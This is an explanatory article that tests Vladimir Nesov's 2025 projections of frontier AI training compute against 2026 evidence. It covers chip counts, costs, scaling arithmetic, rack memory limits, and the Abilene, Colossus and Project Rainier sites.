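# Vladimir Nesov's 2025 projections of AI companies' training compute, checked against 2026

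## What did the June 2025 post predict?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. The companies that build the strongest ("frontier") models have increased it greatly since 2020, and the hardware for the largest training runs now costs billions of dollars. On June 20, 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, published *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a post about which companies would have enough of that hardware through 2026. Nesov expected Google and OpenAI to have enough, thought Anthropic, Meta and xAI might, and saw almost no chance for anyone else.

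### Terms and units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, and FLOP/s measures how fast hardware does it. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. In comments elsewhere on the forum, Nesov puts Meta's Llama-3-405B at 4e25 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 3,000 years. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which cuts the time to about ten weeks. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so the important number is how many a company can get working together on one model. Nesov calls such a group a training system.

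Most of the post is about Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. Its GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Nvidia sells it in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips, the GB200 NVL72, with links between the chips so fast that Nvidia describes the rack as a single massive GPU. A system of 100,000 chips fills about 1,400 racks, and one of 400,000 fills about 5,600. People usually describe datacenters of this size by their electric power. Nesov's figure for 100,000 H100s is 150 megawatts, the average consumption of 121,000 US households. One gigawatt (GW) would supply roughly 800,000 households.

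Chip counts are hard to compare because people use different units. Nesov counts packages, each of which holds two compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic). Others use "GB200" for one die, or for a board that carries two packages, so the same headline number can refer to quantities that differ by a factor of four. Crusoe (2025), which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, announced that each building could operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". Read literally, that is 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million chips, in a building with a little over 100 megawatts. Each chip would get about 30 watts, but an H100 needs 1,500 including its share of the datacenter, so Crusoe must have meant 50,000 chips.

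The number format is another source of ambiguity. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8, and Blackwell chips do twice as many operations per second in FP8. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 2.5e15 FLOP/s for a GB200 chip in BF16 and 5e15 in FP8. NVIDIA's specifications work out at double those rates, probably because they are for matrices in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary pretraining doesn't get this speedup. Published figures for the same rack can therefore range from 1.8e17 to 7.2e17 FLOP/s, and a model's FLOP total is hard to interpret without knowing the format.

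Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes later and produces the "thinking" models. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for RLVR, where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. RLVR requires the model to generate a lot of text, which is much faster when the model fits on one tightly linked group of chips, so Nesov pays as much attention in the post to racks as to chip counts.

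### The projected systems and companies

Nesov describes the frontier as one typical training system for each year.

| Year | Frontier training system | Cost | Nesov's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $5-7bn | Older air-cooled buildings still sufficed |
| 2025 | 100,000 chips in GB200 NVL72 racks | $7-11bn | The first phase of Stargate Abilene is one example |
| 2026 | At least 400,000 chips in NVL72 racks (GB200 or the newer GB300), on a 1 GW campus | $35-45bn, or $30-35bn on top of the 2025 system | The full Stargate Abilene campus sets the lower bound |

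The last row is based largely on a construction plan that was already public. In March 2025 Crusoe had announced eight buildings and 1.2 GW at Abilene, with completion in mid-2026. At 50,000 chips per building, that makes 400,000 chips. Nesov added two predictions: that the plan would roughly hold, and that anyone who wanted to compete would need at least the equivalent of this one campus.

In June 2025, Nesov counted five companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can): Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. OpenAI's first 100,000 chips at Abilene were running or about to be. Google had its own TPU chips in very large linked groups. Anthropic had Project Rainier, a system of 400,000 Trainium 2 chips from Amazon, which Nesov equated with 250,000 H100s or 100,000 GB200 chips.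 Elon Musk had said that xAI had 30,000 "GB200s" in place in Memphis and would soon add 110,000, though Nesov warned that the second number might mean only 55,000 chips. Meta could afford a system of the 2025 size and seemed willing to pay for one.

For 2026, Nesov put only Google and OpenAI "clearly" on the list, though he was unsure whether Google would give enough of its chips to training to match Abilene. He wrote that Amazon, whose hardware Anthropic relied on, and Meta would "probably" have enough chips across several campuses with fast connections between them. He was unsure whether those two would commit the chips to training, and whether xAI would have the money.

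Nesov knew of no other contender. He saw "a tiny fraction of a chance" that Huawei would solve its supply problem and equip some Chinese company. In April 2025, Huawei had announced a linked system larger than Nvidia's rack, but China could not make enough compute dies or high-bandwidth memory.

Based on the Abilene site, Nesov allowed at least 9 months for the buildings, power and liquid cooling, plus 2-3 months to install the chips, and concluded that work on the 2026 systems had to be starting already. His numbers don't quite support that conclusion, because eleven or twelve months counted back from the end of 2026 gives about January 2026. A fast builder could have waited half a year after the post and still finished within the year. The earlier start makes sense if a system has to be ready by mid-2026 to leave time for training, or if nine months is optimistic. Crusoe's schedule suggests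 that it was. The company announced the start of work on the last six buildings at Abilene in March 2025 and expected to finish in mid-2026, some 15 months later. Nesov also thought xAI had to raise its $30-35bn before the end of 2025.

### The exchange about Safe Superintelligence

A commenter drew two lessons from the post. The first was that a lab has no chance at the frontier without large linked groups of chips. The second was that a lab without at least $10bn of investment in 2025 should not be expected to have frontier capabilities in 2026. The first lesson goes further than Nesov did. He wrote that small groups of chips make large reasoning models much slower, and that this becomes a constraint if RLVR grows to use as much chip time as pretraining.

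The reader then asked about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had recently raised $2bn at a valuation of $32bn. Nesov repeated a rumor that SSI was working on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the job it is doing. Existing models start each job without having learned from earlier ones, which Nesov considered the most glaring remaining weakness of language models. He thought that if SSI solved the problem, it would plausibly get access to another company's hardware or be bought. It could hardly catch up alone, because a frontier system for 2026 cost $35-45bn and took at least a year to build. If the solution came only in 2026, the cost would rise, "maybe to $100bn".

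The reply then considers a $500bn training system, which Nesov regarded as the frontier of 2029-2030. He thought nobody would build one without a breakthrough such as test-time training, which might be valuable enough to justify it if it worked. But ideas leak, or competitors find them independently, as happened after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. Rivals that already had frontier compute could then overtake SSI while it was still building the system.

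SSI's later history fits the "access" branch of this reasoning fairly well. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had looked at SSI's research and would invest in the company. SSI would also get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of systems, which would increase its compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected to reach that level within 12 months and had no product at the time. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Nvidia's investment at about $5bn and the total SSI had raised at $7bn. That total is at most a fifth of Nesov's price for a 2026 system. The same article describes SSI's model as updating its own weights while it reads a document, which would match the 2025 rumor, but it presents this as speculation by unnamed experts, and this is weak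 evidence that the method works.

### What would count for or against the claims

The post is about who could get the hardware. It gives no FLOP total for any training run and no parameter count (the number of weights in a model). Nesov gives those figures in other posts and comments, with the model sizes in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*. If the models of 2026 used a surprising amount of compute, that would therefore bear more on those writings than on this post.

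The post also gives no probabilities. Nesov expresses his confidence with words such as "clearly", "probably" and "plausibly". His claim that Anthropic, Meta and xAI would "plausibly" reach the 2026 level is nearly impossible to refute, because it would seem right whether one, two or all three of them did. Most of the testable claims are the firmer ones about Google, OpenAI and everyone outside these five companies.

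A fair test also needs a few conventions. A company should count as having compute if it has access to it, since OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. This somewhat weakens the fundraising claims, because a company that rents chips can leave much of the borrowing to their owner. Chips of different makes need a common measure, and Nesov's conversion by FLOP/s puts the 2026 threshold at about a million H100s. Several campuses should count as one system if their connections are fast enough for a shared training run. Nesov says this too, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10 GW run spread over many sites. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a company uses its chips for training, so the Google reservation may stay unresolved even if everyone agrees on the chip counts.

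| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 frontier starts at 400,000 chips and 1 GW | Abilene, or a system of equal FLOP/s, runs at that size during 2026 | No company has one by the end of the year |
| Such a system costs $35-45bn | Reported costs for a comparable number of chips fall in the range | Costs clearly outside it |
| OpenAI and Google clearly have enough | Both have access to systems at the threshold | Either falls well short, or Google keeps too few chips for training |
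| Anthropic, Meta and xAI plausibly have enough | Any of them gets there | All three miss by a wide margin |
| Nobody else does | No sixth company that is trying to build AGI reaches the threshold | One does; a Chinese company with Huawei chips would count too, though Nesov left a sliver of room for it |
| Work on 2026 systems had to be starting by mid-2025 | Companies that began later have nothing at this scale in 2026 | A late starter has a 1 GW system running before the year ends |
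| xAI needed to raise $30-35bn in 2025 | xAI raises much less and misses the threshold | xAI raises much less and reaches it anyway |
| Large linked groups of chips become a constraint if RLVR grows to rival pretraining | Labs with small groups fall behind or move to larger ones | RLVR grows that much and a lab stays at the frontier with small groups |

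## How do chips, power and money translate into training runs and model sizes?

Most of the arithmetic behind the June post comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay Nesov published a month earlier about how long AI companies can keep increasing training compute. He revised parts of the arithmetic in later posts and comments. It is simple enough to redo by hand, and most of the uncertainty comes from a few inputs that only the companies know.

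### From chips to FLOP

To get the compute of a training run, multiply the number of chips by the peak FLOP/s of each chip, by the share of that peak the run achieves (utilization), and by the length of the run in seconds. Nesov assumes 40% utilization and 3.5 months, which is about 9.2 million seconds. For the full Abilene campus:

400,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 9.2e6 seconds ≈ 3.7e27 FLOP

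Nesov's total for 2026 is 4e27 FLOP, because in May he still allowed for up to 500,000 chips. This total is for BF16, and FP8 would double it. For the 100,000 H100s of 2024 he gives "about 3e26", though his assumptions produce 3.7e26. His two totals therefore imply a 13x increase from 2024 to 2026, when the hardware improved by about 10x.

Power grew more slowly than compute. A GB200 chip at Abilene uses about 2.5 kW of the campus's gigawatt, compared with 1.5 kW for an H100, and provides 2.5 times the compute. So the campus has ten times the compute of a 100,000-H100 system for less than seven times the power. Gigawatts are therefore only a rough measure of compute unless the chip is known.

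Nesov uses the same multiplication to equate the 400,000 Trainium 2 chips of Anthropic's Project Rainier with 250,000 H100s or 100,000 GB200 chips. Both of the latter systems peak at 2.5e20 FLOP/s, so each Trainium 2 chip must do about 6e14 FLOP/s to match them, a bit under two thirds of an H100's speed. A 3.5-month run on any of the three systems comes to about 9e26 FLOP. The systems are equivalent only in arithmetic speed, and they have very different amounts of memory in each linked group of chips.

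The formula's result depends on what "GB200s" means. Musk's 110,000 would be enough for 1e27 FLOP if he meant packages, 5e26 if he meant single dies, and 2e27 if he meant boards.

All of these numbers describe what a system could do if its owner used every chip for one run. In practice, a company also needs chips to serve users and run experiments, and the hardware has to be installed before training starts. Nesov accounted for this in a 2026 essay on model sizes, where he guessed that each leading company had 1-2 GW of its own compute at the end of 2025 and used about 300 MW of it, equivalent to 200,000 H100s, to pretrain its largest model for 2026. At 2e15 FP8 FLOP/s per chip and three months instead of 3.5, that gives 1.3e27 FLOP.

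In this version, a 1 GW Blackwell system like Abilene trains the models of 2027, at 6e27 FLOP in FP8. Nesov's May 2025 figure for Abilene would be 8e27 in the same format, and the difference comes from a shorter training run and rounding. His estimate for the campus therefore hardly changed, but his figure for a 2026 model fell sixfold because he now assumed companies would train it on an earlier, smaller system.

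### From racks to dollars

The June price of $35-45bn, divided among Abilene's 5,556 racks, is $6.3-8.1 million per rack. In May, Nesov had used $4 million per rack and estimated $22-28bn for the whole site.

Nesov explained the gap in a separate forum post. The May price covered the compute equipment but not the buildings, power supply and cooling. People often leave these out because they last much longer than the chips and can normally be reused. But most older datacenters can't power or cool racks this dense, so a company has to pay for new ones at the same time as the chips. Nesov put Crusoe's share of Abilene, which covers the buildings, power and cooling, at $15bn. He also raised the equipment price to about $5 million per rack to include the networking between racks, which brings the equipment to some $27bn. The total is about $42bn, or $7.5 million per rack.

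Outside estimates suggest that Nesov was about right on the cost of the buildings and somewhat high on the equipment. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* puts a rack at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. Bernstein's estimate, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), is $3.4 million per rack for hardware and $2.5 million for infrastructure, or about $35bn per gigawatt. Crusoe's $15bn works out to $2.7 million per rack, close to Bernstein's infrastructure figure. Adding equipment at the SemiAnalysis price would bring Abilene to $37bn, still inside Nesov's range. Nvidia has given a figure of $50-60bn per gigawatt, but Bernstein thinks it reflects more expensive future chips.

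A training run costs far less than the system it runs on. In *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, Nesov spreads the cost of infrastructure over 10-15 years and of hardware over 5, adds electricity and maintenance, and gets $9-11bn per year for 1 GW. At that rate, 3.5 months at Abilene cost about $3bn. He also notes that news reports can price the same gigawatt at $10bn (infrastructure), $30bn (hardware), $45bn (both) or $60bn (a five-year rental contract).

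The cost figures are the basis for the forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Abilene would have 160 times the FLOP/s of that system, or growth of 3.55x per year. Cheaper compute accounts for about 1.4x per year, and the rest comes from spending growth, which Nesov puts at 2.35x per year. If spending kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140bn in 2028 (about $200bn with the buildings) and $770bn in 2030. He considered the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 one out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, compute would grow only 1.4x per year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022-2028 would take until about 2050.

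A commenter objected that Nvidia's profit margins would collapse in such a slowdown, and the same money would then buy more compute. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut in the cost of a system would take less than three years off the 22. The two eventually agreed that about 1.55x per year was plausible, which moves the date to 2045.

### From FLOP to parameters

In pretraining, the model does about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. Hence:

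compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Most large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, the "active" ones, on each token. Their layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 8x sparsity has eight times as many total parameters as active ones.

The formula leaves open how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. For that, Nesov needs the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters. If the ratio is r, the best number of active parameters is the square root of compute/6r. For Abilene's 4e27 FLOP:

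| Sparsity | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 40 | 4.1 trillion | 160 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 8x | 120 | 2.4 trillion | 280 trillion | 19 trillion |
| 32x | 240 | 1.7 trillion | 400 trillion | 53 trillion |

The ratios of tokens to parameters are the weakest part of the calculation. The best-known measurement comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla project, which trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). Meta later measured about 40 for Llama 3 405B, with more compute and a different dataset. Nesov multiplies the 40 by results from a January 2025 paper on mixtures of experts, in which the optimal ratio was 3 times higher at 8x sparsity than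 for a dense model, and 6 times higher at 32x. His ratios of 120 and 240 therefore combine two separate sets of experiments, and he applies them at 100 times the compute of Llama 3.

One commenter objected that Chinchilla's experiments used far less compute than current models do, and that in a newer scaling law called Farseer, the optimal ratio keeps rising as compute grows. Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments went up to only 3e21 FLOP, a two-hundredth of what the final Chinchilla model used. He wrote that he took whatever measurements of the ratio he could find and assumed, "merely on priors", that it stays roughly stable beyond them, without relying on either formula. The commenter answered that a Chinchilla-type formula systematically misses the Farseer data at both ends of the range, which suggests that something more complicated is going on.

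The objection has some merit, because the ratio of tokens to parameters rises from 20 to 40 between Nesov's own two anchors, over a 67-fold increase in compute, though the different data may explain part of the rise. If the ratio doubled once more by 4e27 FLOP, the model with 8x sparsity would need 240 tokens per active parameter. For a given amount of compute, the number of active parameters falls only with the square root of the ratio, so it would drop from 2.4 to 1.7 trillion. The data needed would grow from 280 to 400 trillion tokens. Underestimating the ratio would therefore make the data problem worse but leave the model size roughly the same.

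That problem is already serious at 280 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, whose developers disclosed their dataset sizes, used 36 and 40 trillion. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Nesov proposed repeating the data. In a 2023 paper, repeating a dataset up to about five times worked nearly as well as using that much new text, and some benefit remained up to 15 repetitions. About 46 trillion tokens repeated six times would be enough for the 8x model. A 2028 model with 5e28 FLOP and 32x sparsity would need 1,400 trillion, and he thought repetition would probably not work well at that scale.

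Another commenter noted that the repetition experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Larger datasets may already contain many texts explaining the same thing, and might therefore tolerate fewer repetitions. Nesov answered that ordinary scaling laws already include the diminishing value of similar texts. He added that the alternative to repetition may be worse, since in the same 2023 paper, training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on the whole dataset. Neither of them had a test on datasets larger than a trillion tokens.

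In the 2026 essay, Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens are available, perhaps half of them text. This is a guess, since the leading companies don't publish how much data they have. When a model needs more, he repeats the data and enlarges the model by the same factor. His 2027 model, trained with 6e27 FLOP, would ideally have 2.9 trillion active parameters and train on 350 trillion tokens, 1.75 times the available data. He therefore multiplies the model's size by 1.32, the square root of 1.75, and trains it on the data 1.32 times over. This gives 3.8 trillion active parameters and, at 8x sparsity, about 30 trillion in total.

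### Why the memory in one rack matters

Compute limits how many active parameters a model can have, but all of its parameters have to fit into memory. *Token Economics* (2026) gives the same two limits and a reason not to expect too much from sparsity. In its example, a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters is about as good as a dense model with 1.3 billion, so 64 times the total parameters reduced the active parameters needed by a factor of roughly four.

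The relevant memory is HBM, the fast memory next to each chip. A model generates tokens one after another, and the chips have to read its weights from HBM again for every step. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* describes this for a recent DeepSeek model that uses 6 of its 384 routed experts per layer for each token. Most of the time goes into reading the experts' weights from HBM, and comparatively little into arithmetic. The chips process many requests at once so that they can use the weights they read for more than one request. They also have to store and read the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of each request.

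A tightly linked group of chips (a scale-up world, in Nesov's term) generates tokens faster because its chips can all read their part of the model at the same time. If the model is spread over many small groups, each token is also delayed while data crosses the slower network between them, and adding more small groups doesn't shorten the delay. This makes the model slow or expensive for users. It also slows RLVR training, because the model has to finish long attempts at a task before its weights can be updated, so fewer updates fit into a few months. Prompt reading and pretraining are slowed much less, since the model can process many tokens in parallel.

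Nesov's rule of thumb is that weights should take up at most about half the HBM, with the KV cache in the rest. One parameter takes one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. His October 2025 post has the memory sizes, and the limits follow from them:

| Scale-up world | HBM | Parameters in half of it, at 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
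| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra rack | 6 TB | 3 trillion | 6 trillion |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 14 TB | 7 trillion | 14 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 20 TB | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Google TPUv7 (Ironwood), 256-chip pod | 49 TB | 25 trillion | 49 trillion |

The Trainium row corrects Nesov's June 2025 description of Trainium 2's linked groups as only a bit larger than those of the H100. At 6 TB, they have more than nine times as much memory. Google's lead is a little smaller than it looks, because not every pair of TPUs in a pod is directly linked.

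A model can extend over several racks if each holds some of its layers and passes the results on. In 2026 Nesov worked out how many racks this allows before generation becomes too slow. For the GB200 it goes like this:

- Reading all of a rack's HBM takes 24 milliseconds, so reading the half with the weights takes 12.
- He wants up to 80 tokens per second for each user. With a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and lets the large model check them together, he assumes three tokens per pass, so a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds.
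- With N racks in a row, each pass reads the weights of all N, which takes 12 × N milliseconds. The KV cache adds another 12 in total, because each rack reads only the part that belongs to the requests it is working on.
- 12 × (N + 1) has to stay below 37.5, so N is at most 2.

Two GB200 racks hold 27.6 TB. If half of that stores 4-bit weights, the limit is about 27 trillion parameters. The GB300 has more memory but no more bandwidth, so reading a rack's full memory takes 36 milliseconds. Only one rack fits into the time limit, and the bound drops to 20 trillion. These limits depend heavily on the chosen speed. At 40 tokens per second, the formula would allow five GB200 racks and 69 trillion parameters. The formula also ignores network delays, and Nesov expected a real speed closer to 60 tokens per second than 80.

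Nesov estimates that a compute-optimal model of 2024 with 8x sparsity would have had 4.2 trillion parameters, but a pair of the earlier H100 servers could hold only 1.3 trillion, so memory limited model size that year. The 19-trillion-parameter model from the Abilene calculation would fit on two GB200 racks or, barely, on one GB300 rack, but the 53-trillion-parameter version with 32x sparsity would not fit on either.

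DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, is the obvious counterexample to the idea that the memory of a single server is a major constraint. A commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text consists of 320 chips in 40 separate servers, with about 25 TB of HBM in total. If that works, clever engineering may get around the memory limit of a single server.

Nesov agreed that the setup is economical for DeepSeek, but thought it would become much less so for larger models. Every token has to cross between servers at every layer, and DeepSeek had to restrict each token to experts on at most four servers to keep the traffic down. Its model has only 37 billion active parameters, so it sends little data per token, and a model with 30 times as many would send much more. Nesov thought companies could exceed the efficient range, but would usually keep a model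 smaller if doubling its size made it only somewhat smarter and perhaps three times as expensive to run.

The commenter's example rules out the strong version of the claim, that a model must fit on one or two groups of chips to be usable at all. The weaker version seems right to me, at least in direction, but the threefold penalty is Nesov's illustration, and he gives no measurement of it for a model with trillions of parameters.

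## Which companies had the clusters by December 2026?

By December 2026, all five companies in Nesov's projections probably had at least as much computing power as the full Abilene campus, if rented chips and groups of campuses count. Elon Musk's second datacenter in Memphis and, later, OpenAI's site in Abilene were the only single sites to have reached that size.

Most of the evidence comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks large datacenters using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, and Nesov's 400,000 GB200 chips equal about a million H100s. Its power figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overhead add 20-50%, so Abilene's 824 MW of hardware means a campus of roughly 1-1.2 GW. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of Epoch AI's power figures fall within a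 factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site and users | Date | Hardware power | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | Sep 10, 2026 | 618 MW | ~300,000 Blackwell | 764,000 | Oracle's statement that six buildings are in use |
| | Nov 1, 2026 | 824 MW | ~400,000 Blackwell | 1,019,000 | Estimate for the last two buildings |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor) | Jun 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | Chip counts from SpaceX, date from satellite images |
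| | Late 2026 | 1,246 MW | ~580,000 Blackwell | 1,475,000 | Estimate |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | Oct 17, 2025 | 398 MW | Nearly 500,000 Trainium 2 | 300,000 | Amazon's statement |
| | Oct 19, 2026 | 1,037 MW | Over 1 million Trainium | 818,000 | Estimate from the dates of finished roofs |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | Aug 31, 2026 | 471 MW | ~210,000 B300 | 536,000 | Infrared drone video |
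| | Nov 30, 2026 | 676 MW | ~300,000 B300 | 770,000 | Estimate from planning documents |

Chip counts with a "~" are conversions from Epoch's compute figures, at 2.53 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip.

### Abilene

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building was fully running around the end of September 2025 and the second in late December. Crusoe had planned to finish all eight by mid-2026, but only four were running by then. On September 10, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six. Epoch extrapolated its November 1 date for the last two from the time Building 3 took. That date may be slightly early, because an automatically generated news item, DoNews' *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*, reports that Oracle described the campus on November 20 as nearly complete and already in use for training. So the full system was four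 months late or slightly more.

Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 chips starts from Crusoe's announced 50,000 per building, so it isn't an independent count. It is consistent with the power Oracle reported, though. The 618 MW works out to 2.06 kW per chip for 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI puts a GB200 with its share of the server and other computing equipment at 2.09 kW.

Epoch estimates Abilene's cost at $31.2bn, about a tenth below the bottom of Nesov's $35-45bn range. This is weaker evidence against his range than it seems, because Epoch is evidently applying a general rate. Its cost figures for all the sites in the table work out at $38 million per megawatt, even in Indiana, where the chips are Amazon's own. Abilene's actual cost could easily fall inside Nesov's range.

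OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of the site. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that negotiations had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) gives the size of the expansion as 600 MW, while Epoch AI describes a plan for 2.1 GW in total, about 900 MW more than the original campus. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* says that Oracle called the coverage false, but Oracle's rebuttal was about the eight original buildings and a separate 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. Later that month, O'Brien (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over the neighboring project after OpenAI had declined it. Fortune (2026) reported that a 900 MW power plant will serve Microsoft's part.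 None of this counts against Nesov's projection, which was only about the eight original buildings.

OpenAI also had a lot of compute elsewhere. It disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, when Abilene supplied only about 0.2 GW.

### The Memphis sites

Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. Its first Memphis datacenter has about 230,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, and 340 MW of power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* notes that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole datacenter.

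Power figures for the second site, Colossus 2, show that by "110K GB200s" Musk meant 110,000 full two-die chips. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors using about 210 MW. That is 1.9 kW per processor, the right amount for a two-die chip. The first cluster was running by October 2025. SpaceX added 110,000 GB300s by April 2026 and, on Epoch's dating, at least another 220,000 by mid-June. At that point Colossus 2 passed the equivalent of a million H100s, more than four months before Abilene.

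Nesov thought xAI would need to raise $30-35bn during 2025 to get this far. The company's AI capital spending that year was $12.7bn, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports another $7.72bn for the first quarter of 2026. It may have raised more than it spent, but it evidently didn't have to spend anything like $30bn by December 2025. It installed the chips in stages, and the merger gave it access to SpaceX's money, which included $24.75bn in cash at the end of 2025. Nesov's claim makes most sense for a startup that has to arrange all the financing before it builds.

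It is unclear how much of Colossus 2 remains for SpaceXAI's own models, because Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI coding software, also use the site. The Decoder reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25bn a month under a contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could rent out almost a third of the site at its late-2026 size and still have a million H100-equivalents left.

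### Anthropic's rented chips

Project Rainier's largest campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that it had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips, more than the 400,000 Nesov had counted for the whole project. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the site passed 1 GW of hardware power a year later. The campus draws more electricity than Abilene but has about four fifths of its compute, because Trainium 2 needs more power per operation than Abilene's Blackwell chips.

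Rainier also extends beyond Indiana. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic was using a million Trainium 2 chips across three states. Two campuses in Mississippi are probably part of the project. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts one at 214,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* puts the other at 171,000, though both describe Anthropic's use as speculative. Together with New Carlisle, the campuses total 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

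In April 2026 alone, Anthropic also signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The contracts will take several years to fill. Epoch's median estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The growth of New Carlisle and the rental of Colossus 1 would bring that to about 1.8 million, not counting new Google chips or any part of Colossus 2.

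### Google, Meta and linked campuses

Neither Google nor Meta had a single site of Abilene's size, so both need Nesov's allowance for linked campuses to qualify.

The difficulty is deciding how much a company may add together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates everything the five developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
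|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25-2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01-2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84-1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61-1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55-0.70 million |

Counting a company's whole fleet as one system is too generous, because much of the compute was serving users and it was spread across many sites with unknown connections. By that count, three companies would have met Nesov's 2026 threshold before the year began, with Meta right at the threshold. A single campus isn't necessarily a single training system either, because its owner can divide it among several jobs or customers.

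Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were running. Google says about half its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, including business customers of Gemini. Epoch guesses that DeepMind got about 46% of the total, with a range of 32% to 67%, counting the chips that run Gemini.

Nesov was unsure what share of its compute Google would use for training. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training, presumably including research, at roughly 40% of Google's compute. That would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents of the chips Google has running. Alphabet's accounts weakly support a similar figure. They show $16.8bn in 2025 for a category that is mostly shared AI research, and Epoch infers from this that DeepMind has around a million H100-equivalents for research and training. So Google could probably match Abilene if it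 put most of its research compute into one run, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

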